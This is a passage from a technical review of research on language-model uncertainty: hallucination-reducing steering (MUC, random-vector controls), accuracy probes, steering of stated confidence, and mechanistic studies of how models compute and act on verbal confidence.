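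Another of their measures, the average verbal uncertainty of incorrect responses, rises in Llama-3.1-8B from 0.49 to 0.61. This may reflect more refusals rather than more hedging in wrong answers, because the average seems to include refusals. On PopQA it was already 0.61 before steering, even though Ji and colleagues count every wrong answer there as confident. After steering it was 0.73, and refusals were more common. If refusals score 1, the wrong answers themselves averaged about 0.11 before steering and about 0.08 after, so the extra refusals could account for the entire rise on that dataset.

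With MUC, the average verbal uncertainty of correct answers rises only slightly, from 0.17 to 0.20 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.10 to 0.11 in Llama-3.1-70B. However, this average covers only the answers that are still correct after steering. It leaves out correct answers that turned into refusals, which is the worst harm MUC can do to them.

### Steering with random vectors

The random-vector control on Llama-3.1-8B also shows how much of the fall in confident hallucinations is due to the VUF. Ji and colleagues gave the random vectors the same α and range of values as the VUF. The table gives the rate of confident hallucinations in each condition. The last column is for a version of MUC that uses less compute, in which probes predict SU and VU from the question.

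| Dataset | No steering | Random vectors | VUF | VUF, predicted SU and VU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 23.3 | 20.1 | 19.0 | 22.3 |
| NQ-Open | 40.2 | 35.2 | 26.2 | 28.5 |
| PopQA | 33.7 | 28.8 | 21.6 | 29.7 |

Ji and colleagues describe the random vectors as a slight improvement on the baseline. This is fair for NQ-Open, where the random vectors improve the rate by 5.0 points and the VUF improves it by 14.0. On TriviaQA, the improvements are 3.2 and 4.3 points. With 1,000 test questions, a rate near 20% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the 1.1-point difference is too small to show that the VUF works better than a random vector there.

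On NQ-Open and PopQA, the direction clearly matters. After subtracting the effect of random vectors, the VUF contributes 1.1 points on TriviaQA, 9.0 on NQ-Open and 7.2 on PopQA. The average is 5.8 points, a relative reduction of 18%, compared with 10.1 points, or 31%, in the headline result for this model. Ji and colleagues did not run this control for the other three models, so it is unknown how much their gains would shrink. The VUF extracted from TriviaQA alone does almost as well as the default one, with 26.2% on NQ-Open and 22.4% on PopQA.

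A random vector hardly raises the average verbal uncertainty of incorrect responses, so its apparent benefit can't come mainly from making the model hedge. The flagged questions may tend to be those on which the model's answers vary anyway, in which case any disturbance could lead it to a different answer, sometimes a correct one. Ji and colleagues don't report correct answers or refusals for the random condition, so we can't tell whether the random vectors helped the model or only replaced its errors with some other kind of response.

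*Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (2026) shows why those figures matter. The study used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features, and switched off 200 features to change when a model refuses. The effect was 4 to 8 standard deviations away from that of switching off random features, so by that test the intervention worked. But it also made the model confabulate. When another language model checked the answers to questions about known entities, wrong answers had risen from 62% to 77% and correct ones had fallen from 8% to 0%.

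MUC with the VUF passes this further check, since wrong answers fall in every model and correct ones fall by at most about two points on average. The random-vector control is still easy to beat, because a random vector in several thousand dimensions is almost at right angles to any given direction the model uses, including the VUF. Since so many of the gains are refusals, comparing the VUF with a direction that only triggers refusals would be more informative.

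### Predicting both uncertainties from the question

The full form of MUC takes a lot of computation. For every question, it requires sampling at least ten answers, comparing up to 45 pairs of them for meaning, and having a second model score the wording, all before the user sees a reply. Ji and colleagues list avoiding sampling as one of MUC's advantages, but this is true only of the version that uses probes.

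They call the results of this version somewhat worse but comparable. That is true on NQ-Open, where it keeps 11.7 of the 14.0 points, but it keeps 4.0 of 12.1 on PopQA and 1.0 of 4.3 on TriviaQA. On PopQA and TriviaQA, steering with random vectors and the measured uncertainties worked better than steering with the VUF and the predicted ones. Knowing which answers to steer, and how strongly, therefore seems to matter about as much on these datasets as having the right direction.

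Steering with the probes' predicted values gives a third of the benefit of steering with measured values, and it also makes the model hedge on many more correct answers. On PopQA, the average verbal uncertainty of correct answers is 0.17 without steering, 0.20 with measured values, and 0.39 with predicted ones.

On TriviaQA, the correlation between verbal and semantic uncertainty is, oddly, higher with predicted values (0.86) than with measured values (0.63), even though confident hallucinations barely fell. Ji and colleagues don't comment on this. They may have computed the correlation from the probes' estimates, in which case it mostly shows that two probes trained on the same activations agree. Either way, the two uncertainties can be highly correlated with almost no benefit to the user.

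### Errors that the method cannot reach

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its semantic entropy is 0. SU − VU is then 0 or negative, so α is 0 at any strength setting. MUC would therefore not soften the wrong answer to "a third divided by a half", which the model repeated in all ten samples. This is correct by the standard of faithful expression, since there is no internal uncertainty to express. But users are probably least likely to catch consistent errors, because asking again gives the same answer.

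Ji and colleagues found that wrong answers with low semantic entropy have different causes. Some are errors the model repeats, like the arithmetic one. In another case, the model was asked what William Perkin was trying to synthesise when he discovered the dye mauveine. Its main answer, generated with very little randomness, was "Quinoline", which is wrong, but all ten sampled answers were "quinine", which is right. MUC can't help there either, although simply comparing the main answer with the samples would have revealed the problem.

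The other cases are labelling mistakes. The reference answers for the meaning of "fission" referred to albums and songs called "Split", so the model's correct definition counted as a hallucination. Its classification of plovers as Charadriiformes also counted as one, although that order includes the expected "waders". The judge also marked "America" wrong as the yacht the America's Cup is named after, although it matched the reference. Some of the errors that MUC seems to miss are therefore correct answers that were mislabelled.

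Ji and colleagues don't report how common confident errors with low semantic entropy are, but their figures give a rough lower bound. After steering, Llama-3.1-70B gives confident wrong answers to 32.3% of the NQ-Open questions. Verbal and semantic uncertainty disagree on 15.1% of the questions, meaning that one is above its threshold and the other is below. These disagreements include every confident error with high semantic entropy, so such errors make up at most 15.1% of the questions. The other confident errors have low semantic entropy, and they make up at least 17.2% of the questions, more than half of the confident errors that remain after steering. The same subtraction gives lower bounds of 21.0% for Mistral, 14.3% for Qwen and 7.3% for Llama-3.1-8B.

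The bound assumes that both counts use the same verbal uncertainty scores and threshold, where "low" means below the threshold, not 0. It also includes the mislabelled answers. On TriviaQA, the bound never exceeds 3.0%. Still, the NQ-Open figures suggest that a large part of what remains after MUC is not due to weak steering. MUC would need a better measure of uncertainty to reduce that part.

*Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "proxy failure" for the general problem that most uncertainty measures are based on a model's behaviour and not on whether its answers are true. It proposes learning a mapping from the raw scores to scores that match the truth, using a small number of labelled examples. This would only partly help MUC. If the mapping's only input is semantic entropy, every question with an entropy of 0 gets the same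 corrected score. The model might then hedge a little on all of them, including those it reliably gets right, but the mapping couldn't identify the questions the model repeatedly gets wrong. A probe trained on accuracy might identify them, though steering by its score would aim for calibration rather than faithful expression.

The opposite mistake occurs when varied wording makes a correct answer look uncertain. For Qwen on TriviaQA, questions whose correct answers were lost under steering had an average semantic entropy of 1.98, 86% of the maximum, compared with 0.43 for those whose correct answers were kept. Ji and colleagues attribute the losses to extra details, which add noise to the entropy. Measuring the uncertainty of each claim separately, as Yona and colleagues do when they score faithfulness, would avoid some of these losses, because uncertainty about the details would no longer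 raise the measured uncertainty of the main claim.

The question about the 2013 Grand National is an example of such a mistake. The samples agreed on the horse but not on the details. Before steering, the model named the winner correctly. After steering, it said it couldn't provide the winner because it didn't have real-time data access. That reason is false, since a question about a 2013 race doesn't require real-time data.

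## Numerical confidence and the claim that models know more than they say

A user can also ask a model to state its confidence as a number, but that number is often far too high. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) covers instruction-tuned models that correctly answered only 16% to 29% of MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options each. Their stated confidence averaged 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy.

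Miranda Miao and Lyle Ungar argue in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* that such overconfidence is "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit". In their view, a model's activations already contain a good estimate of how likely it is to be right, but the model doesn't use it when writing the number. If so, developers only need to connect the number to the estimate, without teaching the model anything new about its limits. Miao and Ungar do this by steering. A probe trained on accuracy might also catch mistakes that the model repeats every time, which MUC can't soften.

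### The accuracy probe

The main experiments use the base models Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, which have had no instruction tuning. Miao and Ungar wrote three prompts. In the answer-only prompt, they ask the model to solve a problem and don't mention confidence. In the confidence-only prompt, they ask it to rate, from 0 to 100, how sure it is that it can solve the problem, without solving it. In the joint prompt, they ask for both.

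For the accuracy probe, they had the model solve each problem 50 times and took the share of correct solutions as its empirical accuracy. They then fitted a ridge regression (a linear regression with a penalty on large weights) to predict that share from the residual stream. The activations come from the last token of the answer-only prompt, before the model has started on the problem or been asked about its confidence.

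In Qwen at layer 21, the probe's output correlates with empirical accuracy at r = 0.80. The activations for correct and incorrect answers lie 1.88 standard deviations apart along the probe's direction. If both groups follow a bell curve, a random correct answer falls higher along that direction than a random incorrect one about 91% of the time. On test questions, the probe explains 55% of the variance in accuracy. A second probe, which predicts the model's confidence ratings from activations under the confidence-only prompt, explains 85% of their variance.

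Other groups have found similar gaps. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained a probe on TriviaQA and compared it with the confidence that two reasoning models stated on four sets of factual questions. The probe's expected calibration error was 5 to 38 times lower than that of the stated confidence. For Qwen3-14B on questions about named entities, it was 0.014, against 0.529. The probe also separated right answers from wrong ones better (an AUROC of 0.91 against 0.81), so rescaling the stated confidence would not remove all of the probe's advantage. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared raw stated confidence with probes that predict whether a model's sampled answers will disagree, and found a rank correlation of 0.086 across Qwen2.5 models.

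A probe can be better calibrated than a model's stated confidence without containing extra information. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied an 8B model trained to forecast news events. The probe's calibration error was about half that of the model's stated confidence, 0.044 against 0.093, but both had an AUROC of 0.76. The stated confidence therefore already ranked the forecasts as well as the probe did, and rescaling it might have been enough to match the probe's calibration. For the larger GLM-4.5-Air, the probe also ranked forecasts better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.69. So the claim that models know more than they say holds for some models and tasks, and the size of the gap varies a lot.

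A probe's accuracy does not by itself show that the model "knows" what the probe predicts. A probe learns from labels that mark which questions the model gets right, and the model has no such labels when it writes a rating. The activations may represent only a problem's topic and difficulty, and a probe could learn from the labels that the model usually gets hard geometry problems wrong. Ghosh and colleagues tested for this with a classifier that sees only which words a question contains. In 9 of 11 settings with factual questions, the classifier matched or beat the probe at the first layer where the probe became informative. Deeper layers contained more information. For the Qwen2.5-7B base model on the easier MATH problems, the probe at the best layer reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.70 for the word classifier. Part of what a probe recovers is therefore probably visible in the question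 itself, and part comes from the model's processing of it.

Xi and colleagues also found that their probe is mostly useful for distinguishing between questions, rather than between answers to the same question. Within a question, it ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one only about 65% of the time, and picking the answer with the highest score did about as well as a majority vote. On multiple-choice questions where Qwen3-14B chose the same wrong option every time, the probe still gave an average confidence of 0.67. So there is little evidence so far that a probe can catch repeated mistakes, which semantic entropy misses.

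### The confidence vector

To find a direction that controls the number, Miao and Ungar put each question to the model under 11 framings of the confidence-only prompt. Ten of these add a note. The most cautious note tells the model to assume that it is likely wrong and to rate most problems below 20, while another tells it to trust its reasoning. For each question, they averaged the activations that went with ratings above 75 and subtracted the average for ratings below 25. The vector is the mean of these differences over all questions that had at least one rating on each side:

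v = average over questions of [mean h (ratings above 75) − mean h (ratings below 25)]

Here h is the activation at the chosen layer. Both sides use the same question, so its difficulty cancels out, which isn't true of the VUF. Miao and Ungar write that the design also controls for the framing of the prompt, but the framing is what differs between the two sides. The vector may therefore partly represent having been told to be cautious.

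Before steering, the researchers rescale the vector to the average length of an activation at that layer, so a steering strength α of 0.5 adds a vector half that long. On MATH, a set of competition problems, moving α from −0.75 to 0.75 raised Llama's average rating from 18 to 86, Mistral's from 23 to 99 and Qwen's from 29 to 93. These effects are large, but the added vectors are also large compared with the activations they change.

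### Nearly orthogonal directions

The weights of the accuracy and confidence probes point in nearly unrelated directions. In Qwen, their cosine similarity stays below 0.04 at every layer. This is roughly what chance would produce, because Qwen's activations have 3,584 dimensions and two random vectors with that many dimensions usually have a cosine similarity within about 0.03 of 0.

Miao and Ungar also report a cosine of +0.26 at layer 21. The apparent conflict with the first figure comes from how they obtained the directions. The +0.26 is the cosine between two contrastive directions, both from the confidence-only prompt. One is the mean activation for high ratings minus the mean for low ratings, and the other is the mean activation for high accuracy minus the mean for low accuracy.

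A made-up example with two coordinates shows how both figures can be true. Suppose that the first coordinate is an accuracy signal A and the second a confidence signal C, each with variance 1, and that their correlation across questions is ρ. A probe for accuracy needs only the first coordinate, so its weights are (1, 0). The weights of a probe for confidence are (0, 1). The cosine between the probes is 0 whatever ρ is. But questions with high A also differ from questions with low A in their average C, by ρ times as much. The contrastive accuracy direction is therefore proportional to (1, ρ), and the contrastive confidence direction to (ρ, 1). Their cosine is

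cos = 2ρ / (1 + ρ²)

The probes can be orthogonal while the contrastive directions are weakly aligned if the model is slightly more confident about problems it can solve. A correlation of 0.13 is enough to produce +0.26.

The same example shows that two signals can be correlated even when their readouts are orthogonal. With ρ = 0.9, confidence would follow accuracy closely and the probes would still be at right angles. The cosine between the probes' weights compares only their directions, so it doesn't measure whether the signals they read vary together.

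Miao and Ungar acknowledge in an appendix that linear readouts aren't unique. As a further check, they extracted ten directions that predict accuracy and ten that predict stated confidence at each layer. The average angle between the two sets ranged from 76.0° to 79.6° across layers, compared with 79.1° for random sets of the same size. Removing the ten accuracy directions from the activations left the confidence probe with 96% to 99% of its explained variance, and removing the ten confidence directions left the accuracy probe with 72% to 96%. Removing a quantity's own directions reduced its explained variance to about 0, so the ten directions contain the linear information about it.

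The most relevant check for the example is canonical correlation analysis, which finds the combinations of the two sets of directions that vary together most strongly. The highest correlation was 0.40, and most layers gave between 0.23 and 0.36, so the two signals overlap only slightly. However, the accuracy directions alone explained only 17% to 28% of the variance in accuracy in these checks, compared with 55% in the main text, and a weak signal makes any overlap harder to detect.

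All these measurements are correlational and describe the activations at only one point in the text. A model could estimate its accuracy at another point, for instance while it answers, and then store the result along a different direction. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) argues for something like this. A direct test would push activations along the accuracy direction and check whether the rating changes. The steering experiments push only along the confidence direction. They show that this direction affects the rating, but they don't show whether the model ignores its estimate of accuracy.

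Even a real separation between a model's internal accuracy estimate and its stated confidence wouldn't show what causes overconfidence. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identifies a compact circuit that inflates stated confidence and reports that intervening on it improves calibration considerably. Overconfidence could also come from a readout failure, in which the model doesn't use its internal estimate when it states its confidence. Both explanations predict ratings that are too high and accuracy that a probe can recover, so the geometry can't be used to tell them apart.

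### Answering and rating in one prompt

Under the joint prompt, the cosine between the contrastive directions is negative at every layer and reaches −0.63 at layer 15. Miao and Ungar call this the reasoning contamination effect. They suggest that solving a problem and assessing oneself compete, and that signs of effort on a hard problem raise the rating when they should lower it. In the two-coordinate example, a cosine of −0.63 requires a correlation of about −0.35, which means the model would give higher ratings to problems it tends to fail. Anyone could check that prediction from the ratings and answers, without the activations.

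The name of the effect doesn't fit the experiment well. The joint prompt in the appendix tells the model to "first rate your confidence" and then to solve the problem step by step, so the model writes the number before there is any reasoning to contaminate it. The activations come from even earlier, at the last token of the prompt, which Miao and Ungar say they use throughout. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence stated before reasoning, which can only reflect the question, from confidence stated afterwards, which can also reflect the answer. The confidence-only and joint prompts both elicit the first kind.

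The prompts differ in the text just before the point where the activations are taken. The confidence-only prompt ends with "Confidence:", so the model is about to write a number, while the joint prompt ends with instructions on how to format the final answer. This difference could change the directions a lot even if reasoning and self-assessment don't conflict. The measured reversal may well be real, but it seems to be caused by the prompt rather than the reasoning.

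Direct evidence on whether reasoning distorts stated confidence is mixed. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that on questions models got wrong at every depth of reasoning, deeper reasoning made them more confident in their wrong answers. The expected calibration error rose by 7 percentage points for OpenAI's o3-mini and by 2 for a Claude model. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models are better at stating their confidence than ordinary instruction-tuned models. Sarfati and colleagues forced a 32B forecasting model to answer without reasoning and got almost the same ratings as with it, with a rank correlation of 0.90 on their main test set. The last two results would be hard to explain if reasoning generally distorted stated confidence.

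Miao and Ungar give a second argument for separating the tasks. When they steered the rating during joint generation, stronger steering reduced the model's accuracy. This is a good practical reason to use two passes, although one would expect adding a large vector to the activations to reduce accuracy while a model is doing mathematics.

### Steering the number to the probe's estimate

Miao and Ungar first use the accuracy probe to get a target confidence from the problem, and adjust it with a monotone correction fitted on validation questions. They then find the steering strength α that should make the model state that target. To do this, they try 41 values of α from −2 to 2 on the validation questions and record the average rating at each. This gives a transfer curve from strength to rating, which they use to look up the strength for the target confidence.

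Suppose the probe predicts a 35% chance that Llama will solve a MATH problem. Llama's average rating on MATH is 29.3 at an α of −0.50 and 37.4 at −0.25, and a straight line between these points reaches 35 at about −0.32. Miao and Ungar fit a smooth curve instead, so their value would differ slightly. They give Llama the confidence-only prompt, add −0.32 times the vector while it writes the rating, repeat this 50 times, and average the ratings to get the final confidence. Llama solves the problem in a separate pass without steering, so its answer doesn't change.

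In the two-stage method, the steering strength depends only on the target, not on the rating the model would have given without steering. An α of −0.32 lowers Llama's average rating by about 10 points, from 45 to 35. If Llama would have rated a problem at 60, the same α might leave the rating near 50. The method is therefore right on average but keeps some of the model's own errors. MUC handles this better because its α depends on the gap between internal and verbal uncertainty.

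The table gives the expected calibration error on MATH, in percentage points. Token probability is the log-probability confidence of the predicted answer. SteerConf, an earlier method, combines ratings obtained under cautious and confident prompts. The last column gives the average distance between a problem's rating and its empirical accuracy, before and after steering.

| Model | Token probability | Stated, unsteered | SteerConf | Stated, steered | Average distance |
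|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 14.9 | 46.3 | 3.7 | 20.2 → 10.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 73.5 | 35.1 | 24.3 | 3.3 | 40.0 → 9.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.0 | 36.0 | 19.5 | 10.7 | 36.9 → 11.8 |

Steering greatly reduces calibration error in all three models, by a factor of 4.0 for Llama, 10.6 for Mistral and 3.4 for Qwen. Miao and Ungar describe the improvement as 4 to 7 times, but these factors range from 3.4 to 10.6.

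However, the calibration error is easy to reduce here. Token probabilities overstate accuracy by 68 to 75 points, so the models can't be solving more than about a quarter to a third of the problems. Without steering, their average ratings are 45 (Llama), 65 (Mistral) and 66 (Qwen). Most of the unsteered error therefore comes from ratings that are too high overall, and giving every answer a rating equal to the model's average accuracy would remove it. Xi and colleagues found that a monotone rescaling of Qwen3-14B's stated confidence cut its calibration error on TriviaQA from 0.178 to 0.013, slightly below the probe's 0.015. The same rescaling left an error of 0.274 on the other three datasets.

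The last column is better evidence, because a constant rating can't track differences in accuracy between problems. After steering, ratings differ from a problem's accuracy by 9 to 12 points on average, which is a meaningful improvement on a 0-to-100 scale. But this result uses an average over 50 ratings, and a user who gets only one would see a larger error.

### Transfer to other datasets and to instruction-tuned models

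The confidence vector that Miao and Ungar took from MATH isn't specific to mathematics. They also applied it to MMLU (exam questions), TriviaQA and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Moving α from −0.75 to 0.75 raised Llama's average rating on MMLU from 4 to 76 and Mistral's from 8 to 86, with similar ranges on the other two datasets.

Qwen's ratings started at 64 on MMLU and moved only between 58 and 69. Miao and Ungar attribute this narrow range to the high starting point, which leaves less room for increases, but that doesn't explain why the ratings hardly fell either. Ji and colleagues also found that Qwen responded weakly, and attributed this to the size of its activations. Miao and Ungar scale the vector to that size and still get a weak response outside MATH, so the explanation from Ji and colleagues seems incomplete, at least for stated confidence.

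The effect sizes in the transfer experiment can't safely be compared with those in the experiment that used vectors from each dataset, because the two must have differed in something besides the vector. When α is 0, there is no steering, so the average rating for a given model and dataset shouldn't depend on the vector. But for Llama on MMLU, it is 18.7 in the transfer experiment and 48.5 in the other.

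Vectors from base models also change the ratings of the instruction-tuned versions. Instruction-tuned Llama gives an average rating of 88 without steering, 86 at an α of −0.25, 39 at −0.50 and 11 at −0.75, so the response is far from linear. Miao and Ungar conclude that instruction tuning leaves the confidence direction largely in place, and that overconfident instruction-tuned models may still have the underlying signal. The first conclusion follows from the data, but the second also requires the accuracy probe to carry over, and the change in ratings can't show that it does. Likewise, the transfer experiments show that steering changes ratings on new datasets, but not that it improves calibration there, because the calibration results cover only MATH.

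### What steering adds to the probe

If the probe already gives a calibrated number, a developer could show the user that number instead of steering the model. In the two-stage method, the rating is the probe's target after it has passed through an average transfer curve and 50 noisy samples. Steering can't add information about accuracy that the probe lacks, apart from what the model's own rating contributes, and the stated confidence is in most cases at best as good as its target. Settling this would require comparing the steered rating with the corrected probe output, but the corrected output isn't among the four sources of confidence in the calibration results.

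Steering has scientific value because it shows that the rating responds to a direction researchers can control. It would also have practical value if the goal were to make the answer's wording more cautious, which a number next to the answer can't do. But Miao and Ungar produce the rating in a separate pass that contains no answer, so their pipeline doesn't use steering this way.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence*, come closer. They have Qwen3-4B solve a mathematics problem and then fill in a field stating whether it is confident. It writes "yes" for 97.5% of problems. If a probe on the activations between the answer and that field predicts that a confident answer would be wrong, the method rescales the outputs of attention heads in the next few layers. This turned 82% of the unwarranted "yes" responses into "no", along with 11%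 of the warranted ones, and reduced the calibration error from 21.9 to 11.7 points. Ordinary steering with a difference in means left the error at 21.9. That is weak evidence against Miao and Ungar, because Li and colleagues added a unit vector scaled by at most 8 at a single token, which was probably a much smaller change than Miao and Ungar made.

In this design, the answer stays fixed and the rating appears in the same response. Still, detection depends on the probe, and a developer could get much the same result by replacing "yes" with "no" whenever the probe fires. Steering, like the probe, requires access to the activations, so it can't help a user with only a text interface unless the provider runs it. For this reason, Xi and colleagues use their probe to create training data. They replace the confidence in the model's sampled responses with the probe's scores and fine-tune a model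 on the result. The fine-tuned model then gives the better number without a probe or steering.

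## The view that stated confidence reflects the model's own assessment

Miao and Ungar argue that when a model writes "80%", the number has little to do with any estimate the model has made of its chances of being right. The main evidence against this comes from three 2026 papers by Dharshan Kumaran and coauthors. They find that a model evaluates its answer before it is prompted to, and that its stated confidence draws on the stored result. But the latest of the three papers suggests that this evaluation is mostly not about whether the answer is correct.

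### Confidence stored right after the answer

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* compares two hypotheses about how models produce stated confidence, as opposed to hedging. A model might work out its confidence only when asked, by looking back at the question and the answer. Or it might evaluate the answer as soon as the answer is complete, store the result in its activations and retrieve it when asked, which the researchers call cached retrieval.

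Most of the experiments use Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 62 layers, on TriviaQA. The model first answers each question. A new prompt then gives it the question and its answer, followed by a line break and instructions to choose one of ten categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without reasoning. The prompt ends with "Confidence:", and the model writes the category. A token in a transformer can only draw on earlier tokens, so the activation at the newline right after the answer can't depend on the request for a rating. If the model computes its confidence on request, at the final colon, steering the newline's activation towards high or low confidence should hardly change the rating.

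The researchers took the difference between the mean activations for 25 answers rated "Almost certain" and 25 rated "No chance", all of them correct. They added it to one token's activation at one layer, scaled to 6% or 15% of that activation's length. (Miao and Ungar added vectors up to three quarters as long as the activation.) Adding it at the newline raised or lowered the ratings, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. Adding it at the final colon also changed the ratings, most strongly at layers 30 to 35. Adding it at the token after the newline or the token just before the answer had no effect.

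At the larger strength, these edits go slightly outside the natural variation of the activations, although the paper claims they stay within it. The cosine similarity between steered and unsteered activations at the newline drops to 0.992, while 95% of natural pairs lie above 0.998. But an equally large push at the next token didn't change the ratings, so a crude disturbance is unlikely to explain the effect.

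To test the effect of the newline alone, the researchers overwrote the answer's tokens with averages from other questions. Gemma then gave its lowest confidence rating to answers it had rated highly. Restoring the newline's original activation at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none. In the reverse experiment, they left the answer intact and replaced only the newline's activation with an average, which partly disrupted the ratings. The researchers point out that the damaged answer still affects every other token, so a repair at one token and one layer can't undo all the damage. They also allow that caching may be one of several overlapping mechanisms, which is consistent with the 24.3% recovery.

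The swap experiment tests whether the newline holds an assessment of confidence or only the content of the answer, from which later layers would work out a rating. The researchers moved the newline's activation from a low-confidence answer into the prompt for a high-confidence one, and vice versa. The rating shifted towards the confidence of the answer the activation came from, most strongly at layer 26, although the question and answer in the prompt hadn't changed. Swaps between answers of similar confidence, also matched for length, produced much smaller shifts. This is the most convincing of the experiments, because content from another answer should have disrupted the rating in no particular direction.

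Tokens get information from earlier tokens through attention, and the last experiment cuts single attention links to trace how information about the answer reaches the rating. Cutting the links from the final colon to the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than cutting a link to an irrelevant token, so the colon doesn't seem to get its information directly from the answer. Cutting the link from the colon to the newline had no effect in the full prompt, where more than a hundred tokens of instructions lie between them and can pass the information along. In a much shorter prompt, which asks for a digit from 0 to 9, the same cut at layers 30 to 36 changed about 21% of the ratings, and cutting the links from the newline to the answer at layers 22 to 28 changed about 20%. The order of the layers fits a path from the answer to the newline to the colon.

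All this is good evidence that the rating depends on something the model computes before it is asked for a rating. It is weaker evidence that the model computes this whenever it answers a question, because the answers came from an earlier prompt that began with the confidence instructions. The prompt used for the measurements also begins by introducing an answer the model gave earlier. Strictly, the experiments show a model evaluating its answer as it rereads it.

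The pattern held for numerical ratings, for mathematics and exam questions, and for Qwen2.5-7B, though Qwen again responded more weakly to steering, even with vectors scaled to the size of its activations. In the reasoning model Magistral Small, restoring the newline's activation after damage to the rest of the response brought back much of the lost confidence. Swapping in the newline's activation from another answer moved the rating towards that answer's rating, mostly upwards, but replacing it with an average had no effect. Magistral's reasoning text also carried information about confidence, most of it at the very end, and the final colon could presumably use that information instead of the newline's. Magistral is also hard to test because it rated about 92% of its answers "Almost certain".

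### More than token probabilities

The stored signal could still be a trivial one. Perhaps the newline just records how probable the answer's tokens were, and the rating repeats that. To check, the researchers computed six summaries of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens: the mean, minimum, maximum and variance, and the values for the first and last tokens. They then fitted regressions that predict the rating from the summaries alone and from the summaries together with the newline's activation. The difference in explained variance is what the activation adds:

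R²(added) = R²(activation and summaries) − R²(summaries)

The six summaries explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, and the activation at layer 40 explained another 38%. For comparison, Gemma's ratings of the same questions in two runs correlated at 0.63, so one run's ratings explain only 40% of the variance in the other's. Consistent with this, steering, restoring or averaging out the activation at the token just before the answer did not change the rating, even though that activation directly determines the probabilities of the answer's first token.

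The researchers conclude that stated confidence is second-order, a term from neuroscience for confidence that comes from a separate evaluation of a decision. First-order confidence would come directly from the same evidence that produced the decision. Only a second-order signal could flag an answer as wrong after the model has settled on it.

The evidence rules out stated confidence being a simple readout of token probabilities, but the extra variance isn't necessarily information about correctness. The average log-probability of the answer's tokens separated Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for the stated confidence. So whatever the newline adds, it doesn't make the stated confidence a better predictor of correctness than the average log-probability, which takes almost no compute. The six summaries also don't include semantic entropy, so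 uncertainty about meaning may account for part of the 0.38.

### Confidence and the decision to answer

If a model evaluates its answers, the evaluation might also affect its behavior. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They recorded each model's log-probability confidence in its chosen option, rescaled on separate questions to match accuracy, and asked for a category rating in a separate pass. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer every question.

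Log-probability confidence from the first round predicted these abstentions well. GPT-4o was about 12 percentage points less likely to abstain when this confidence was 0.1 higher, and it was equally likely to answer or abstain at about 0.77. The question's difficulty, its topic and the ease of finding relevant text on Wikipedia were much weaker predictors. In all four models, stated confidence also predicted abstention even after accounting for log-probability confidence, although it was worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The correlation between the two measures was only about 0.3 to 0.4.

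Kumaran and colleagues then steered Gemma 3 27B at the last token before its choice. Without steering, it abstained on 28.2% of the questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the answered questions was 59.2% at the low-confidence extreme and 53.7% at the high-confidence extreme. At the high-confidence extreme, the model answered about 60 more questions per 100, about 30 of them correctly.

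This is strong evidence that the direction controls abstention, but weaker evidence that it represents confidence. To build the vector, the researchers contrasted questions on which the best option was far more probable than abstaining with questions on which it was only a little more probable. The vector is therefore partly a direction for or against abstaining. Using a mediation analysis, the researchers attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the real options. This analysis has the same weakness, because Gemma always takes the most probable option, so a shift in these probabilities is almost the same as a change in the decision.

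Kumaran and colleagues also found that a linear readout of Gemma's activations at the token just before the answer explained 58% of the variance in log-probability confidence and 39% of the variance in stated confidence. Adding either kind of confidence to the activations did almost nothing to improve predictions of the other. They infer that both come from a single, richer internal state.

This seems to clash with *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, in which the token before the answer had no influence on the rating. The format of the questions probably explains much of the difference. In a multiple-choice question the options are already in the prompt, so the model can weigh them before it picks one, whereas with a trivia question it has nothing to evaluate until it has written an answer. Consistent with this, the readout explained almost nothing at the end of the multiple-choice question,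 before the options. A readout also shows only a correlation. In the trivia experiments, a separately tuned regression on the pre-answer activation explained about 20% of the variance in ratings, against about 75% at the newline, but changing the pre-answer activation did not affect the ratings. Kumaran and colleagues showed that steering at the pre-answer token changes abstention, but they did not test whether the state there causes the stated rating.

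### What the assessment is about

A rating that comes from the model's own evaluation would be useful to a reader if the evaluation were about correctness. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that it is closer to a readiness to stand by the answer. The experiment has two phases. In the first, a model answers a question, and a separate prompt asks how confident it is. Nothing so far mentions abstaining. In the second, the model sees the question and its answer again and decides whether to commit, so that the answer goes to a (fictitious) user, or to abstain. Each confidence measure from the first phase can then predict two things about the same answer, namely whether it was correct and whether the model later abstained. Kumaran compares them with a simple difference:

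gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

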